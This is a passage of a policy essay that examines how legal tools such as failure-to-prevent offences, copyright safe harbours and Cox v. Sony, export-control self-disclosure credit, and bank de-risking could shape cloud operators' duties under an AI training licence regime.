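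If helping with an unlicensed training run were a crime in Britain, an operator would be guilty whenever its head of cloud sales knowingly did so, however good its controls were. A failure-to-prevent offence would add liability mainly for what junior staff, agents and resellers did.

### Do compliance programmes reduce violations?

The main argument for the defence is that it gives companies a reason to prevent crimes and spares those that have tried. It also puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows more than a prosecutor about its own staff training, files and controls. But if compliance programmes exist mostly on paper, the defence protects companies that are good at keeping records.

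Research gives some support to both sides. *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared large American companies' ethics programmes with their records of workplace-safety violations and found no sign that the programmes reduced violations.

Healy and Serafeim (2016), in *An Analysis of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts*, had more encouraging results. They used Transparency International's ratings of what 480 large companies disclosed about their anticorruption efforts. Companies rated lower than expected for their circumstances later faced more corruption allegations in the media. These companies also reported faster sales growth in highly corrupt regions, which suggests that firms lose some sales when they take prevention seriously.

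Neither study can prove that a programme caused the difference. An honest company may both write better policies and pay fewer bribes. Another may set up a programme because it has just been in trouble, or discover more violations because its programme works.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied when companies keep their promises to regulate themselves. Among American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, heavily inspected sites were more likely to follow through, and sites with poor compliance records were less likely to. On this evidence, a compliance defence works best where regulators also inspect, and is least useful for the firms that most need to improve.

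Inspectors would find a large training run easier to detect than a bribe, because the run appears in the operator's usage logs while a bribe is designed to leave no trace. A regulator could test whether an operator's procedures work by comparing a sample of those logs with the operator's licence checks, without waiting for a prosecution.

#### What an untested defence costs

Uncertainty about the defence can lead to over-refusal. The operator in the first section stands to make $10 million in profit from a customer and could lose $1 billion, so it refuses when the risk of punishment is above 1 percent. Suppose it sees a 1.5 percent chance that the rental will lead to a prosecution for failing to prevent an unlicensed run. If it expects to prove its defence half the time, its risk of punishment is 0.75 percent and it serves the customer. If it has made the same checks but expects to succeed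 only one time in five, the risk is 1.2 percent and it refuses.

An operator might pay legal costs for years before its defence succeeds. The Ultra investigation lasted eight years. The defence may therefore be of little use to a small operator, though a large one could afford to argue it. Skansen suggests that being small does not excuse a firm from keeping records.

### Drafting a "failure to prevent unlicensed training" offence

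The tax offence is the best British model for an AI licence, because it covers staff who help a client to break the law. A version for compute operators might read as follows:

1. An operator commits an offence if an unlicensed run takes place on its computing power and somebody acting for the operator deliberately helped the customer to train without a licence.
2. People acting for the operator include its employees, agents and subsidiaries, and resellers that sell on its behalf.
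3. Prosecutors must prove the unlicensed run and the deliberate help. They do not have to convict the customer or the helper first, or show that the operator's directors knew.
4. The operator has a defence if it proves that it had the procedures that were reasonable in all the circumstances, given the size of the rental and what it could see and control.
5. The operator automatically has this defence if, before the run, it confirmed the customer's licence with the issuing authority and identified the customer's real owners, and if it then compared actual with declared use each month and acted on any mismatch.
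6. The operator also has a defence if it was not reasonable to expect any procedures, for instance because the rental was too small for a run that needs a licence.

Suppose a salesperson at the cloud provider coaches the shell company to describe its training run as "research computing" to avoid the licence check. The provider would be guilty unless it could prove one of the defences. If it had let sales staff approve their own customers, its defence would probably fail. It would have a much better case if a separate team had checked the order and the salesperson had deceived that team.

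The fifth clause departs from British practice by adding a safe harbour. This gives operators the certainty that Skansen lacked, but it also protects an operator whose employee helped a customer forge a licence that fooled the issuing authority. Drafters could withdraw the protection if a manager responsible for the checks took part in the forgery.

#### A customer is not an agent

If the shell company had lied to everybody, nobody acting for the provider would have deliberately helped it, so the provider would have committed no offence under this draft. It would need no defence, even if it had never asked for a licence. Customers usually receive an operator's services and do not act on its behalf. The Home Office draws a similar line for fraud by not treating people who provide services to a company, such as its outside lawyers or engineers, as its associates. A colocation host would therefore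 not normally count as acting for the cloud provider that rents its space.

Drafters could close the gap by making the operator guilty whenever a customer trained a model without a licence, unless the operator proved that it had reasonable procedures. But the analogy with bribery would then be much weaker. A company chooses its agents, instructs them, pays them and can dismiss them. In a section 7 case, the agent also pays the bribe to win business for the company. A developer trains a model for its own benefit and may be hiding the run from the operator. The operator earns its rent whether or not the customer has a licence, although it may charge more to a customer that others have refused.

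Several of the six principles are also less useful when the wrongdoer is a customer. An operator can train and discipline its staff, but not a shell company that rents its compute. Due diligence and monitoring would still help, and the law could require them directly, as SB 1047 would have done for some customer checks.

A separate civil duty would work better for customers' conduct. Any operator that supplied enough computing power for a training run that needs a licence would have to make the checks in clause 5, and would pay a penalty for skipping them even if no training followed. An operator that made the checks and was deceived would owe no penalty. The criminal offence would then apply only where somebody acting for the operator had deliberately helped the customer.

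## Copyright safe harbours for hosts and internet providers, and Cox v. Sony

Section 512 of the US copyright statute, added by the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, gives web hosts a safe harbour. A host owes no damages for a pirated film on its servers if it didn't know about the film, removes it after a complaint and ends service to repeat infringers. It does not have to search for piracy. In March 2026, however, the Supreme Court decided in Cox v. Sony that providers who knowingly keep serving pirates are usually not liable even without the safe harbour, so they now have little need for it.

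### What a host has to do

The U.S. Code has separate conditions for firms that carry data, temporarily copy it, host it or link to it. A host loses its protection if it knows that material is infringing, or is aware of facts that make this apparent, and doesn't remove the material "expeditiously". Awareness of such facts is close to "reason to know" on the first section's scale of fault. The host must also not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must register a contact for complaints, and adopt and reasonably implement a policy of ending service to repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

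Under the statute, protection does not depend on monitoring. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain" in which internet companies are shielded from most liability and copyright owners get the companies' cooperation.

A complaint has to identify the copyrighted work and the location of the infringing copy. If it leaves out essential details, a court can't use it as evidence that the host knew about the infringement. The complainant must declare under penalty of perjury that it has authority to act for the copyright owner, but only has to state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.

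The host then removes the material and tells the customer, who can object in a counter-notice. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days after the counter-notice unless the complainant sues. A host that follows this procedure in good faith is not liable to the customer for the removal, even if the material was lawful. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim in a notice or counter-notice can owe damages. A court can order a host to close a named customer's account even if the safe harbour protects the host from paying damages.

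#### The European version

Article 6 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) contains a similar exemption, but for illegal content of every kind. A host is exempt if it has no actual knowledge of the illegality, or if it acts quickly once it does. For damages claims, it must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. According to van de Kerkhof's *To Host or Not to Host*, lawyers generally consider this exemption unchanged from the EU's 2000 directive on electronic commerce.

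Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor. Under Article 7, a host doesn't lose its exemption because it investigates voluntarily and in good faith, but it still has to act on what it finds. This partly addresses the concern, raised in the first section, that careful operators create evidence against themselves. Breaches of the Act's separate duties carry fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover (Eurojust, 2024).

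Both exemptions concern information that a customer stores. In an unlicensed training run, every stored file might be lawful and only the computation illegal, so a firm that rents out processing power couldn't rely on either exemption.

### Cox v. Sony

Cox Communications provides internet access to about six million subscribers. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) describes how Sony and other music companies used the firm MarkMonitor to trace illegal file-sharing to particular connections. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years, or more than 200 a day.

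Cox said it warned subscribers after their second notice. After more notices, it cut off their access until they responded, and later until they phoned and heard a warning. At 13 notices, a subscriber could lose service altogether. Cox ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement during this period, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also pointed to messages in which employees seemed reluctant to lose subscribers' payments. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement reported to it.

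A court in an earlier case had denied Cox the safe harbour for these years, so Cox had to argue that it wasn't liable in the first place. Stohr's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits* reports that in 2019 a jury found that Cox had wilfully infringed and awarded $1 billion, almost $100,000 for each of more than 10,000 works. An appeals court threw out the award in 2024 because Cox had not profited directly from its subscribers' piracy. But it upheld the finding that Cox had contributed to the piracy, reasoning that it was enough to supply a product knowing that the recipient would use it to infringe.

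#### What the Supreme Court requires beyond knowledge

All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and six joined Justice Thomas's majority opinion. It requires proof that the provider intended customers to use its service for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this in only two ways:

- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement through specific acts. The makers of the Grokster file-sharing software did this by marketing it as a tool for piracy.
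- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony itself benefited from this test in 1984, when the Court found that people could lawfully use its Betamax recorder to watch television programmes later.

Cox had done neither. Under the opinion, a provider isn't liable merely for knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) says that the majority seemingly rejected the older test of knowledge plus a material contribution.

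Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result but objected to limiting liability to two routes. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could without risk sell a connection to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for years of piracy. She wrote that this "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", and Cox's own lawyer had conceded that the provision would no longer do anything. The majority answered that section 512 creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable. Cox Communications welcomed the ruling that providers "are not copyright police" in *U.S. Supreme Court Sides with Cox in Landmark Internet Copyright Case* (2026).

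Firms take precautions to qualify for a safe harbour only if they would otherwise face liability. If a licensing law left compute operators' liability for courts to work out, an American court might well follow Cox and find none, because AI chips have many lawful uses and a provider that merely knows about an unlicensed run hasn't encouraged it. But the decision interprets copyright law, and Congress can write a different rule for compute. According to the opinion, Congress usually creates liability for other people's violations expressly. A licensing law should therefore state the operator's duty and penalty first, and then the conditions that protect the operator from liability.

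### When a general service aids a wrongdoer

Justice Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox aided and abetted its subscribers. The Supreme Court had examined aiding and abetting in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). After a gunman acting for the Islamic State killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, the family of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. They argued that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms but did too little to remove it.

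The Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and the companies had treated the group like their billions of other users. The family did not allege that the gunman had ever used the platforms. The Court also found that the family had identified no general duty to cut off customers who use a service for illegal purposes. It observed that legislatures had apparently imposed such duties by statute when they wanted them.

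The exceptions matter more for compute operators. The Court said a firm might be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way, or sold goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group amounted to helping with an attack. It cited a 1943 case about a drug company that had mailed far more morphine than normal to an illicit operation. The more direct and substantial the help, the less a plaintiff may have to prove about the firm's state of mind.

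Renting out 40,000 chips involves much more direct help than providing a social media account. The provider negotiates a contract, reserves a cluster and probably assigns engineers to keep it running. But lawful developers place equally large orders, so size alone wouldn't make the provider a participant. Splitting the order into smaller contracts to avoid a licence check would be far stronger evidence of participation.

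Cox also knew less about its users than a cloud provider does. Justice Sotomayor found no intent to help because the notices identified only a connection, and Cox couldn't tell which person in a house or dormitory was sharing files. She thought a court could infer intent from near-certain knowledge of a specific wrong. The provider in our example knows which company is using the 40,000 chips. If the licensing authority told the provider that this company had no licence, and the provider's logs showed training, it might well be liable under her reasoning, though not under the majority's. A colocation host is more like Cox when Cox sells connections to a smaller internet provider, whose thousands of users Cox can't identify.

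### Do hosts remove too much?

The best-known evidence on section 512 comes from *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). The study used a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from more than 108 million that an online archive had collected over six months in 2013. Researchers read each request and the material it targeted, if that material was still online.

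About 28 percent of the requests were questionable, for instance because they didn't properly identify the work or because the use might have been lawful. In about one in 25 requests, the targeted material plainly didn't match the work. One request to remove a song by the singer Usher pointed to the film "House of Usher". In a separate sample of 1,732 requests about Google's image search, 70 percent were questionable, but one person had sent more than half of the sample. Without her requests, the figure was 37 percent.

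These figures measure bad requests, which a service can reject. To learn how services respond, Urban and colleagues surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen service providers and senders of notices. Most providers said they removed material when unsure, and four complied with every request. One described leaving disputed material up as "betting the company". Customers rarely contested removals, and only one respondent received more than a handful of counter-notices a year.

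One objection, made on a University of Akron blog, is that the sample was small and covered essentially one search engine. More than 99 percent of the requests concerned Google's web search, so the percentages may not hold for ordinary hosts. The sample size is less of a problem, because a random sample of 1,826 gives a margin of error of about two percentage points. Google partly funded the work but, according to the researchers, had no say in the methods or results. The researchers gave senders the benefit of the doubt when the material had disappeared, which probably lowered the count of bad requests.

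Later research is more scattered. Erickson and Kretschmer (2018), listed in the evidence review by the copyright research centre CREATe, followed 1,839 music video parodies on YouTube and found that takedowns removed about a third in four years. The study did not assess which parodies were lawful. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) cautions that many researchers in this field have a particular interest in free expression, and that there is little data on how often hosts wrongly leave material up.

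Hosts' incentives make some over-removal likely. If a host earns $1 from a customer's file and could owe $150,000 for it, the maximum for wilful infringement of one work, it is better off removing the file whenever the chance of liability exceeds about 0.0007 percent. Almost any complaint therefore justifies removal, just as a bank may close an unprofitable account on a small suspicion. A compute operator has more reason to resist, because it would lose a customer worth $10 million in profit. The copyright figures therefore can't be used to predict how often operators would suspend lawful training runs.

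### Why private notices would miss a training run

Copyright notices depend on somebody who suffers a loss, watches for violations and complains. File-sharing is visible from outside, so MarkMonitor could trace it without Cox's help. Nobody outside the data center can watch a training run this way, and its potential victims may be the general public. Rival developers might complain, but they could also use false complaints to delay a competitor. Stopping 40,000 chips costs about $1.9 million a day in unused computing power, at $2 an hour per chip.

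A late notice also helps a copyright owner, because removing a film stops further copying from that site. Once an AI model is trained, however, the customer can copy it elsewhere, and deleting the provider's copy after that achieves very little. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and can be copied in less than half an hour over a connection of 10 gigabits a second.

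A rule against repeat infringers wouldn't help much either, because the shell company needs only one training run and then dissolves. Even a policy of ending service at the second notice, rather than the thirteenth, would never affect it.

### An official notice with a short clock

A notice could still work if the licensing authority sent it during the training run. The authority might learn of the run from a whistleblower, an inspection or power meter readings. Article 9 of the Digital Services Act offers a partial model. When a court or agency orders a host to act against specific illegal content, the order must give reasons, and the host must report whether and when it complied. The duty to comply has to come from other law, so a licensing statute would need to create it.

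A possible timetable is:

| Time after the notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | The operator's registered contact confirms that the notice is genuine |
| 12 hours | The operator pauses the run, blocks copying of the model, and preserves the logs and the latest saved version |
| 3 days | The customer can produce a licence or show that it is not doing training that needs one |
| 7 days | The operator restores service unless a court has extended the suspension |

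In our 90-day example, 12 hours of further training is about 0.6 percent of the run. Developers routinely save partly trained models, so a lawful customer could resume after a suspension with little lost work. A week-long suspension would still cost it about $13 million of computing time, compared with $27 million over the 10 business days that section 512 allows before restoration. The authority should compensate customers for mistaken suspensions, and operators that obey a notice in good faith should owe them nothing. Private complaints should go to the authority, which can investigate before ordering a suspension.

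The notice would also establish what the operator knew, because it would name the customer and the chips. The law could then penalise a missed deadline heavily without a dispute over red flags or intent. The daily penalty would need to be well above the $1.9 million in rent that the operator collects by leaving the chips on.

If operators only had to act on official notices, they would have little reason to look for unlicensed runs themselves, and the authority would have 90 days to find the shell company without their help. Hosts can't easily judge millions of files for infringement, which helps justify excusing them from monitoring. A compute operator has few customers large enough for such a run and already meters their use, so it should still have to check the licence before the run and compare actual with declared use during it.

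A colocation host could also receive a notice, even though it can't see which of its tenant's customers is training a model. It could stop the run only by cutting power or access to the servers, which might interrupt service to lawful customers and destroy evidence. The authority should therefore first notify the firm that controls the customer's access, and notify the host only if that firm misses the 12-hour deadline.

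## Self-disclosure credit in export and sanctions cases

An authority can order a training run to stop only if it has discovered the run. Similarly, the US agencies that enforce export controls and sanctions see few of the transactions they regulate, so they encourage voluntary self-disclosure. A firm that reports its own violation before the government finds out pays a smaller penalty and may avoid prosecution.

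### Why an authority would reward a confession

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyses the economics of reducing penalties for violators who confess. Suppose an authority catches one violator in five and fines each one it catches $100 million. A violator that keeps quiet loses $20 million on average. If the authority accepts slightly less than $20 million from anyone who confesses, violators will confess. A firm deciding whether to break the law still expects to lose about $20 million, so the deterrent is nearly as strong as before.

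When violators confess, the authority saves the cost of finding them. Kaplow and Shavell identified a second advantage, which is that these violators pay a sure penalty instead of risking a much larger one.

Let p be the chance of detection, F the penalty for a violator that keeps quiet, and R the penalty for one that confesses. A firm that weighs gains and losses evenly confesses if

R < p × F

A 50 percent penalty discount is enough to make disclosure worthwhile only if the firm thinks the authority is more likely than not to catch it otherwise. If the firm puts that chance at one in five, the discount has to exceed 80 percent.

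In the model, violators know they have broken the rules. In practice, a company may find out months later from an audit, and by then its auditors, lawyers and some of its staff know too. Any of them might tell the government, so the probability of detection, p, rises and a smaller discount may be enough to persuade the company to disclose. But a company that never audits itself has no findings to disclose, and the discount gives it no reason to start auditing.

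### One rental under two penalty tables

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury agency that enforces US sanctions, can fine a firm that did not know its customer was under sanctions. Under OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines*, the starting point for the fine depends on whether the firm disclosed the violation and whether the case is "egregious". When OFAC decides whether a case is egregious, it gives most weight to whether the firm acted wilfully or recklessly and how much it knew, according to JD Supra.

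The maximum fine for each violation of the main sanctions statute is twice the value of the transaction or $377,700, the figure given in OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025), whichever is greater. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that this figure still applies because a government shutdown left no October 2025 inflation figure, which was needed to calculate an increase. For each export violation, the maximum is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

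BIS's *Guidance on Charging and Penalty Determinations in Settlement of Administrative Enforcement Cases* uses the same four categories as the Treasury's table, but with different amounts. It generally values a lease at the lease amount, so the price of a rental would probably determine the fine.

Suppose a businessman under US sanctions secretly owns the shell company, and the cloud provider has rented it 40,000 chips for $173 million. Suppose also that the rental needed an export licence, which the provider didn't have, and that each agency counts the rental as one violation. The starting points would be:

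| | Treasury | BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, disclosed | Half the transaction value, capped at $188,850: **$188,850** | Up to half the transaction value: **up to $86 million** |
| Not egregious, not disclosed | An amount from a schedule, capped at $377,700: **$377,700** | Up to the transaction value: **up to $173 million** |
| Egregious, disclosed | Half the statutory maximum: **$173 million** | Up to half the statutory maximum: **up to $173 million** |
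| Egregious, not disclosed | The statutory maximum: **$346 million** | Up to the statutory maximum: **up to $346 million** |

Under the Treasury's table, disclosure halves the provider's fine, but a finding that the case is egregious multiplies it by more than 900. A provider that isn't sure how officials will classify its conduct can't predict how much it will be fined if it discloses. The caps on fines apply to each violation, so OFAC could also raise the total by treating every invoice as a separate violation.

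BIS used to cap the starting point for non-egregious cases too, but it removed the cap in September 2024. Export Compliance Daily (2024) described the change as giving the bureau more discretion to impose higher fines. Because of the words "up to", BIS can also start much lower. Both agencies then adjust the figure for factors such as the firm's cooperation and the quality of its compliance programme.

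#### A decision to keep quiet

Under the BIS guidelines, a firm that finds a significant violation and chooses not to report it can expect a heavier penalty if BIS finds out. This should lead more firms that know about a violation to report it.

It could also discourage firms from looking for violations. The guidelines partly counter this by treating recklessness, and any arrangement meant to keep the firm from finding out about them, as reasons for a heavier penalty.

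BIS may respond to a minor disclosed violation with only a warning letter, or close the case without action. For violations that deserve more than a warning but did no serious harm to national security, BIS can impose a suspended denial order. The firm then keeps its access to American goods as long as it meets conditions such as training its staff.

### When prosecutors stay away

BIS and the Treasury impose civil penalties, but the Department of Justice decides whether to prosecute. Since March 2026, the department has had a single policy for nearly all corporate crime, and its National Security Division has confirmed that the policy covers export and sanctions cases. According to Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions*, the department will generally decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses its misconduct, cooperates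 fully and fixes the problem, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The division's 2024 policy usually offered such companies a non-prosecution agreement, which is less favourable.

A company can still benefit if aggravating circumstances rule out that result or if its report came too late to count as voluntary. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ Releases New Uniform Corporate Enforcement Policy* describes the terms as a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no outside monitor, and 50 to 75 percent off the fine. The policy doesn't protect individuals.

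Reporting only to BIS generally does not earn credit from prosecutors, though they may make exceptions for good-faith reports to another agency. A provider that finds a suspicious rental must therefore decide whether to approach prosecutors before it knows whether any of its staff broke the law deliberately. If it waits until its investigation is complete, the government may find out first.

### What firms have paid

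Seagate and Bosch both sold goods to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, but only Bosch voluntarily disclosed its violations. The sales fell under a rule that extends US export controls to foreign-made goods produced with certain American technology.

Seagate sold Huawei 7.4 million hard drives, worth about $1.1 billion, in 2020 and 2021. Its two main rivals had stopped selling to Huawei when the rule changed, but Seagate decided its own drives weren't covered. It did not disclose the sales. In 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million, still the largest standalone civil penalty in BIS history, according to Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

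Bosch sold sensor chips and software for phones and cars to Huawei from 2020 to 2024. BIS (2026) valued the sales at $72,369,361. Other companies had warned Bosch that the rule might apply, and one mentioned Seagate's penalty. Rosenbaum and colleagues report that Bosch staff overlooked the warnings and that the company's export-control team in the United States had two employees.

Bosch told the Department of Justice about the sales while its internal investigation was still under way. It also disciplined staff and added 66 people to its compliance organisation. In June 2026 the department declined to prosecute, on condition that Bosch give up $11.4 million in profits. BIS fined it $36,184,680, half the value of the shipments. The agencies credited Bosch's payments against each other, so it will pay about $36 million in total. If Bosch had kept quiet and BIS had found out, the starting point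 for the fine could have been as high as $72 million, or $145 million if BIS considered the case egregious. Bosch might also have faced prosecution.

The biggest chip-related settlement of 2026 was with Applied Materials, which had shipped chip-making equipment through South Korea to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker. BIS rejected the company's argument that assembly in Korea had made the equipment a Korean product, according to Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026). Applied Materials had made no voluntary disclosure and paid $252.5 million, the legal maximum of twice the equipment's value. Disclosure would have halved the maximum starting point for the penalty.

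Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, sold its products to a blacklisted Chinese military university that was using another name. Employees at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was. Cadence didn't voluntarily disclose the sales and pleaded guilty in 2025. It paid about $140 million, according to *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026).

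#### The salesperson at MilliporeSigma

A salesperson at MilliporeSigma, an American supplier of laboratory chemicals, helped a customer pose as a buyer for a University of Florida laboratory. The customer got discounted products and sent them to China with false export documents. The scheme was much like the one in the British section, where a salesperson coached the shell company to evade the licence check. MilliporeSigma's compliance staff noticed suspicious orders, and the company contacted prosecutors within a week of hiring outside lawyers, before it knew how far the scheme went.

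In May 2024 the Department of Justice declined to prosecute the company, which paid nothing. The salesperson and the customer both pleaded guilty.

| Firm | Goods and approximate value | Disclosed voluntarily? | Paid | Payment as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | Hard drives, $1.1 billion | No | $300 million | 27% |
| MilliporeSigma (2024) | Laboratory chemicals, $13 million | Yes | Nothing | 0% |
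| GlobalFoundries (2024) | Chip wafers, $17 million | Yes | $500,000 | 3% |
| Cadence (2025) | Chip-design products, $45 million | No | $140 million | 310% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | Chip-making equipment, $126 million | No | $252.5 million | 200% |
| Bosch (2026) | Sensors and software, $72 million | Yes | $36 million | 50% |

Most of the firms that disclosed paid much less, but some of them had also committed less serious violations. GlobalFoundries shipped to a blacklisted company because of a data-entry error, whereas staff at Cadence's subsidiary knew they were dealing with one. Firms with innocent explanations have more reason to disclose, so the table can't show how much of the difference in penalties came from disclosure.

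It is also awkward for BIS that Bosch, which disclosed its violations, paid 50 percent of the value of its sales, while Seagate, which did not, paid 27 percent. BIS may have become tougher since 2023. In their joint statement on Megaspeed, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice said that export-control penalties had risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration. A company deciding whether to disclose in 2026 would therefore learn more from the Applied Materials case than from the Seagate case.

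### Why firms might still keep quiet

In June 2022, BIS began resolving most reports of minor violations within 60 days. By the following spring, it had seen no material change in the number of disclosures, according to WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure Policy*. Faster handling apparently didn't persuade many more firms to report violations. This evidence predates the 2024 penalty guidelines and the 2026 prosecution policy, so it can't show whether those have been better at encouraging disclosure.

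The credit may be too small to persuade firms to disclose. Exyte, a German firm that builds chip factories, disclosed sales connected with a blacklisted Chinese company and paid $1.5 million, when the maximum was more than $5 million. Even with this large discount, Exyte would have expected to pay less by staying silent if it had thought its chance of detection was below about 30 percent. The law firm Troutman warned that if the government becomes more aggressive about penalising firms that disclose, others may deal with violations internally.

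After a confession, shareholders may also claim that the company misled them, and a lender may call in its loan. If these claims would cost $100 million whenever the violation became public, the provider in the table would lose $273 million by confessing to an egregious violation, or $446 million if it stayed silent and was caught. It would confess only if it put the chance of detection above 61 percent, instead of 50 percent. Companies that stay silent can face such claims too, as Seagate did when shareholders sued it in 2023 after its penalty.

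Generous credit may also bring in more reports than an agency can use. An exporter with thousands of shipments can make clerical errors in many of them, and reporting them all may be its safest course. Since 2024, BIS has encouraged firms to combine minor violations in a quarterly report. A training licence requirement would produce fewer such reports because few customers rent enough chips to need a licence.

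### Credit that falls as the run continues

Huawei already had Bosch's sensors when Bosch reported itself, so the report could stop only future shipments. An operator that reports an unlicensed training run on the tenth day gives the authority a chance to stop it before most of the computation is done. If the operator waits until the customer has copied the finished model, the authority can only look for the copies. An early report should therefore receive much more credit than a late one.

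The illustrative schedule below assumes a 90-day run and a full penalty of $346 million, twice the price of the rental. An operator that reports during the run pays 0.3 percent of the full penalty for each day the run has lasted, or about $1 million a day.

| When the operator reports | Share of full penalty | Penalty | What the authority can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training starts | 0% | Nothing | Prevent the run |
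| Day 10 | 3% | $10 million | Stop it with 89 percent of the computation undone |
| Day 45 | 13.5% | $47 million | Stop it halfway |
| Day 89 | 26.7% | $92 million | Secure the model before the customer copies it |
| After the run, before the authority knows of it | 40% | $138 million | Look for copies |
| Never, and the authority finds out | 100% | $346 million | Look for copies, probably later |

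Increasing the penalty daily avoids the sudden jumps that monthly bands would create. If the penalty stayed the same from day 31 to day 60, an operator that became suspicious on day 32 would have little reason to hurry.

The increase isn't enough by itself, because the operator collects about $1.9 million in rent each day it waits. It should also have to hand over the rent from the day its logs first showed training that contradicted the customer's declaration. The schedule would not apply to operators that made the required checks and were still deceived.

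Some credit must remain after training ends, because the authority still needs to know that the model exists and who has it. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, the 40 percent penalty would persuade an operator to report a completed run only if the operator thought the chance of detection was above 40 percent. If inspections were rare and the chance was 10 percent, the penalty for a late confession would have to be below $35 million, and the law would deter very little. Better inspections would allow the authority to set a higher penalty for late confessions and still receive them.

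Lawmakers could remove one reason for delay by letting a single report count with every agency, including prosecutors. They could also give the most credit to the first firm in a supply chain to report. American antitrust prosecutors give immunity only to the first member of a cartel to confess, so each member has to worry that another will confess first. If a lessor's landlord, reseller and chip supplier each had an independent 20 percent chance of reporting the same run, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 49 percent. Confessing late for 40 percent of the full penalty would then cost the lessor less on average than staying silent, even if the authority had no inspectors. Firms that report second should still get some credit for new evidence, because the landlord's power readings may be of little use without the lessor's customer records.

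## Bank de-risking under anti-money-laundering penalties

Firms can reduce their penalties by reporting that they served a customer they should have refused, or they can turn doubtful customers away at the start. Many banks chose to turn customers away after the US government began fining them billions of dollars for handling money from criminals and sanctioned countries. Regulators use the term "de-risking" for closing or refusing whole classes of accounts instead of judging each customer's risk. Compute operators required to check for AI licences would face a similar choice, so the customers that banks dropped give some idea of who might lose access to AI chips.

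### Billion-dollar fines and $500 accounts

Suppose a shop that sends migrants' wages abroad earns its bank $500 a year after costs. If the bank closes the account and the shop was honest, the bank loses the $500 and usually owes the shop nothing. If it keeps the account and the shop is laundering drug money, it risks a penalty like the $1.9 billion that HSBC paid in December 2012. A bank that wanted to minimize its expected loss would close the account if it put the chance of such a penalty above about one in four million.

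Fines this large punish years of failures across many accounts, so a single money-transfer shop adds very little to a bank's risk. But a bank can also decide whether to serve these shops as a group, and ten thousand of them would bring in only $5 million a year.

In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas was fined $8.9 billion for violating US sanctions against Sudan, Cuba and Iran. *Broken Relationships* (Borchert, De Haas and colleagues, 2023) reports that it had set aside only $1.1 billion. Banks expected enforcement against money laundering to become stricter too. The South China Morning Post's *Financial Stability Board chronicles the demise of correspondent banking* described large banks closing thousands of accounts across entire markets. Standard Chartered gave thousands of small businesses in the United Arab Emirates a month's notice that it would close their accounts.

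### The retreat of correspondent banks

A bank in Sarajevo usually can't pay an exporter in Ohio directly. It needs an account with a larger international bank, called a correspondent, which makes the payment for it. The Financial Stability Board (2018), which coordinates national financial authorities, reported that the number of active correspondents fell by 15.5 percent between January 2011 and the end of 2017. In economies smaller than $10 billion, the number of foreign banks dealing with each local bank fell by 23.4 percent, compared with 8.4 percent in economies larger than $1 trillion.

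The decline reached 20 percent by 2018, according to Rice and von Peter (2020) in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, and about 25 percent by 2020, according to official figures relayed by WOCCU, a credit-union association. But the value of cross-border payments rose over the same years, and payment messages grew faster in the small economies that lost the most relationships than in larger ones. Rice and von Peter found that few countries lost access completely, because banks could still reach most of them through longer chains of intermediaries. Longer chains can be expensive because, as Smets (2025) points out in *Cross-border payments*, every bank in a chain repeats the compliance checks. Smets also notes that payments cost more in countries with fewer correspondents.

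#### Did the fines cause it?

Rice and von Peter found that, after allowing for growth and trade, losses of correspondent banks were about 20 percentage points greater in countries that the international standard-setter on money laundering had repeatedly listed as high-risk. Corrupt countries also lost more. Mergers explained little of the loss, since most mergers between major banks came before 2012.

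This pattern could reflect banks' fear of fines, but it could also reflect a sensible decision to avoid places where they were likely to meet criminals. Rice and von Peter consider part of the retreat an intended result of the rules. In a survey they cite, about 40 percent of banks said they had ended relationships because of a change in business strategy. About a third said the cost of due diligence or other economic reasons had made relationships unprofitable, and 22 percent gave compliance or reputation as the reason.

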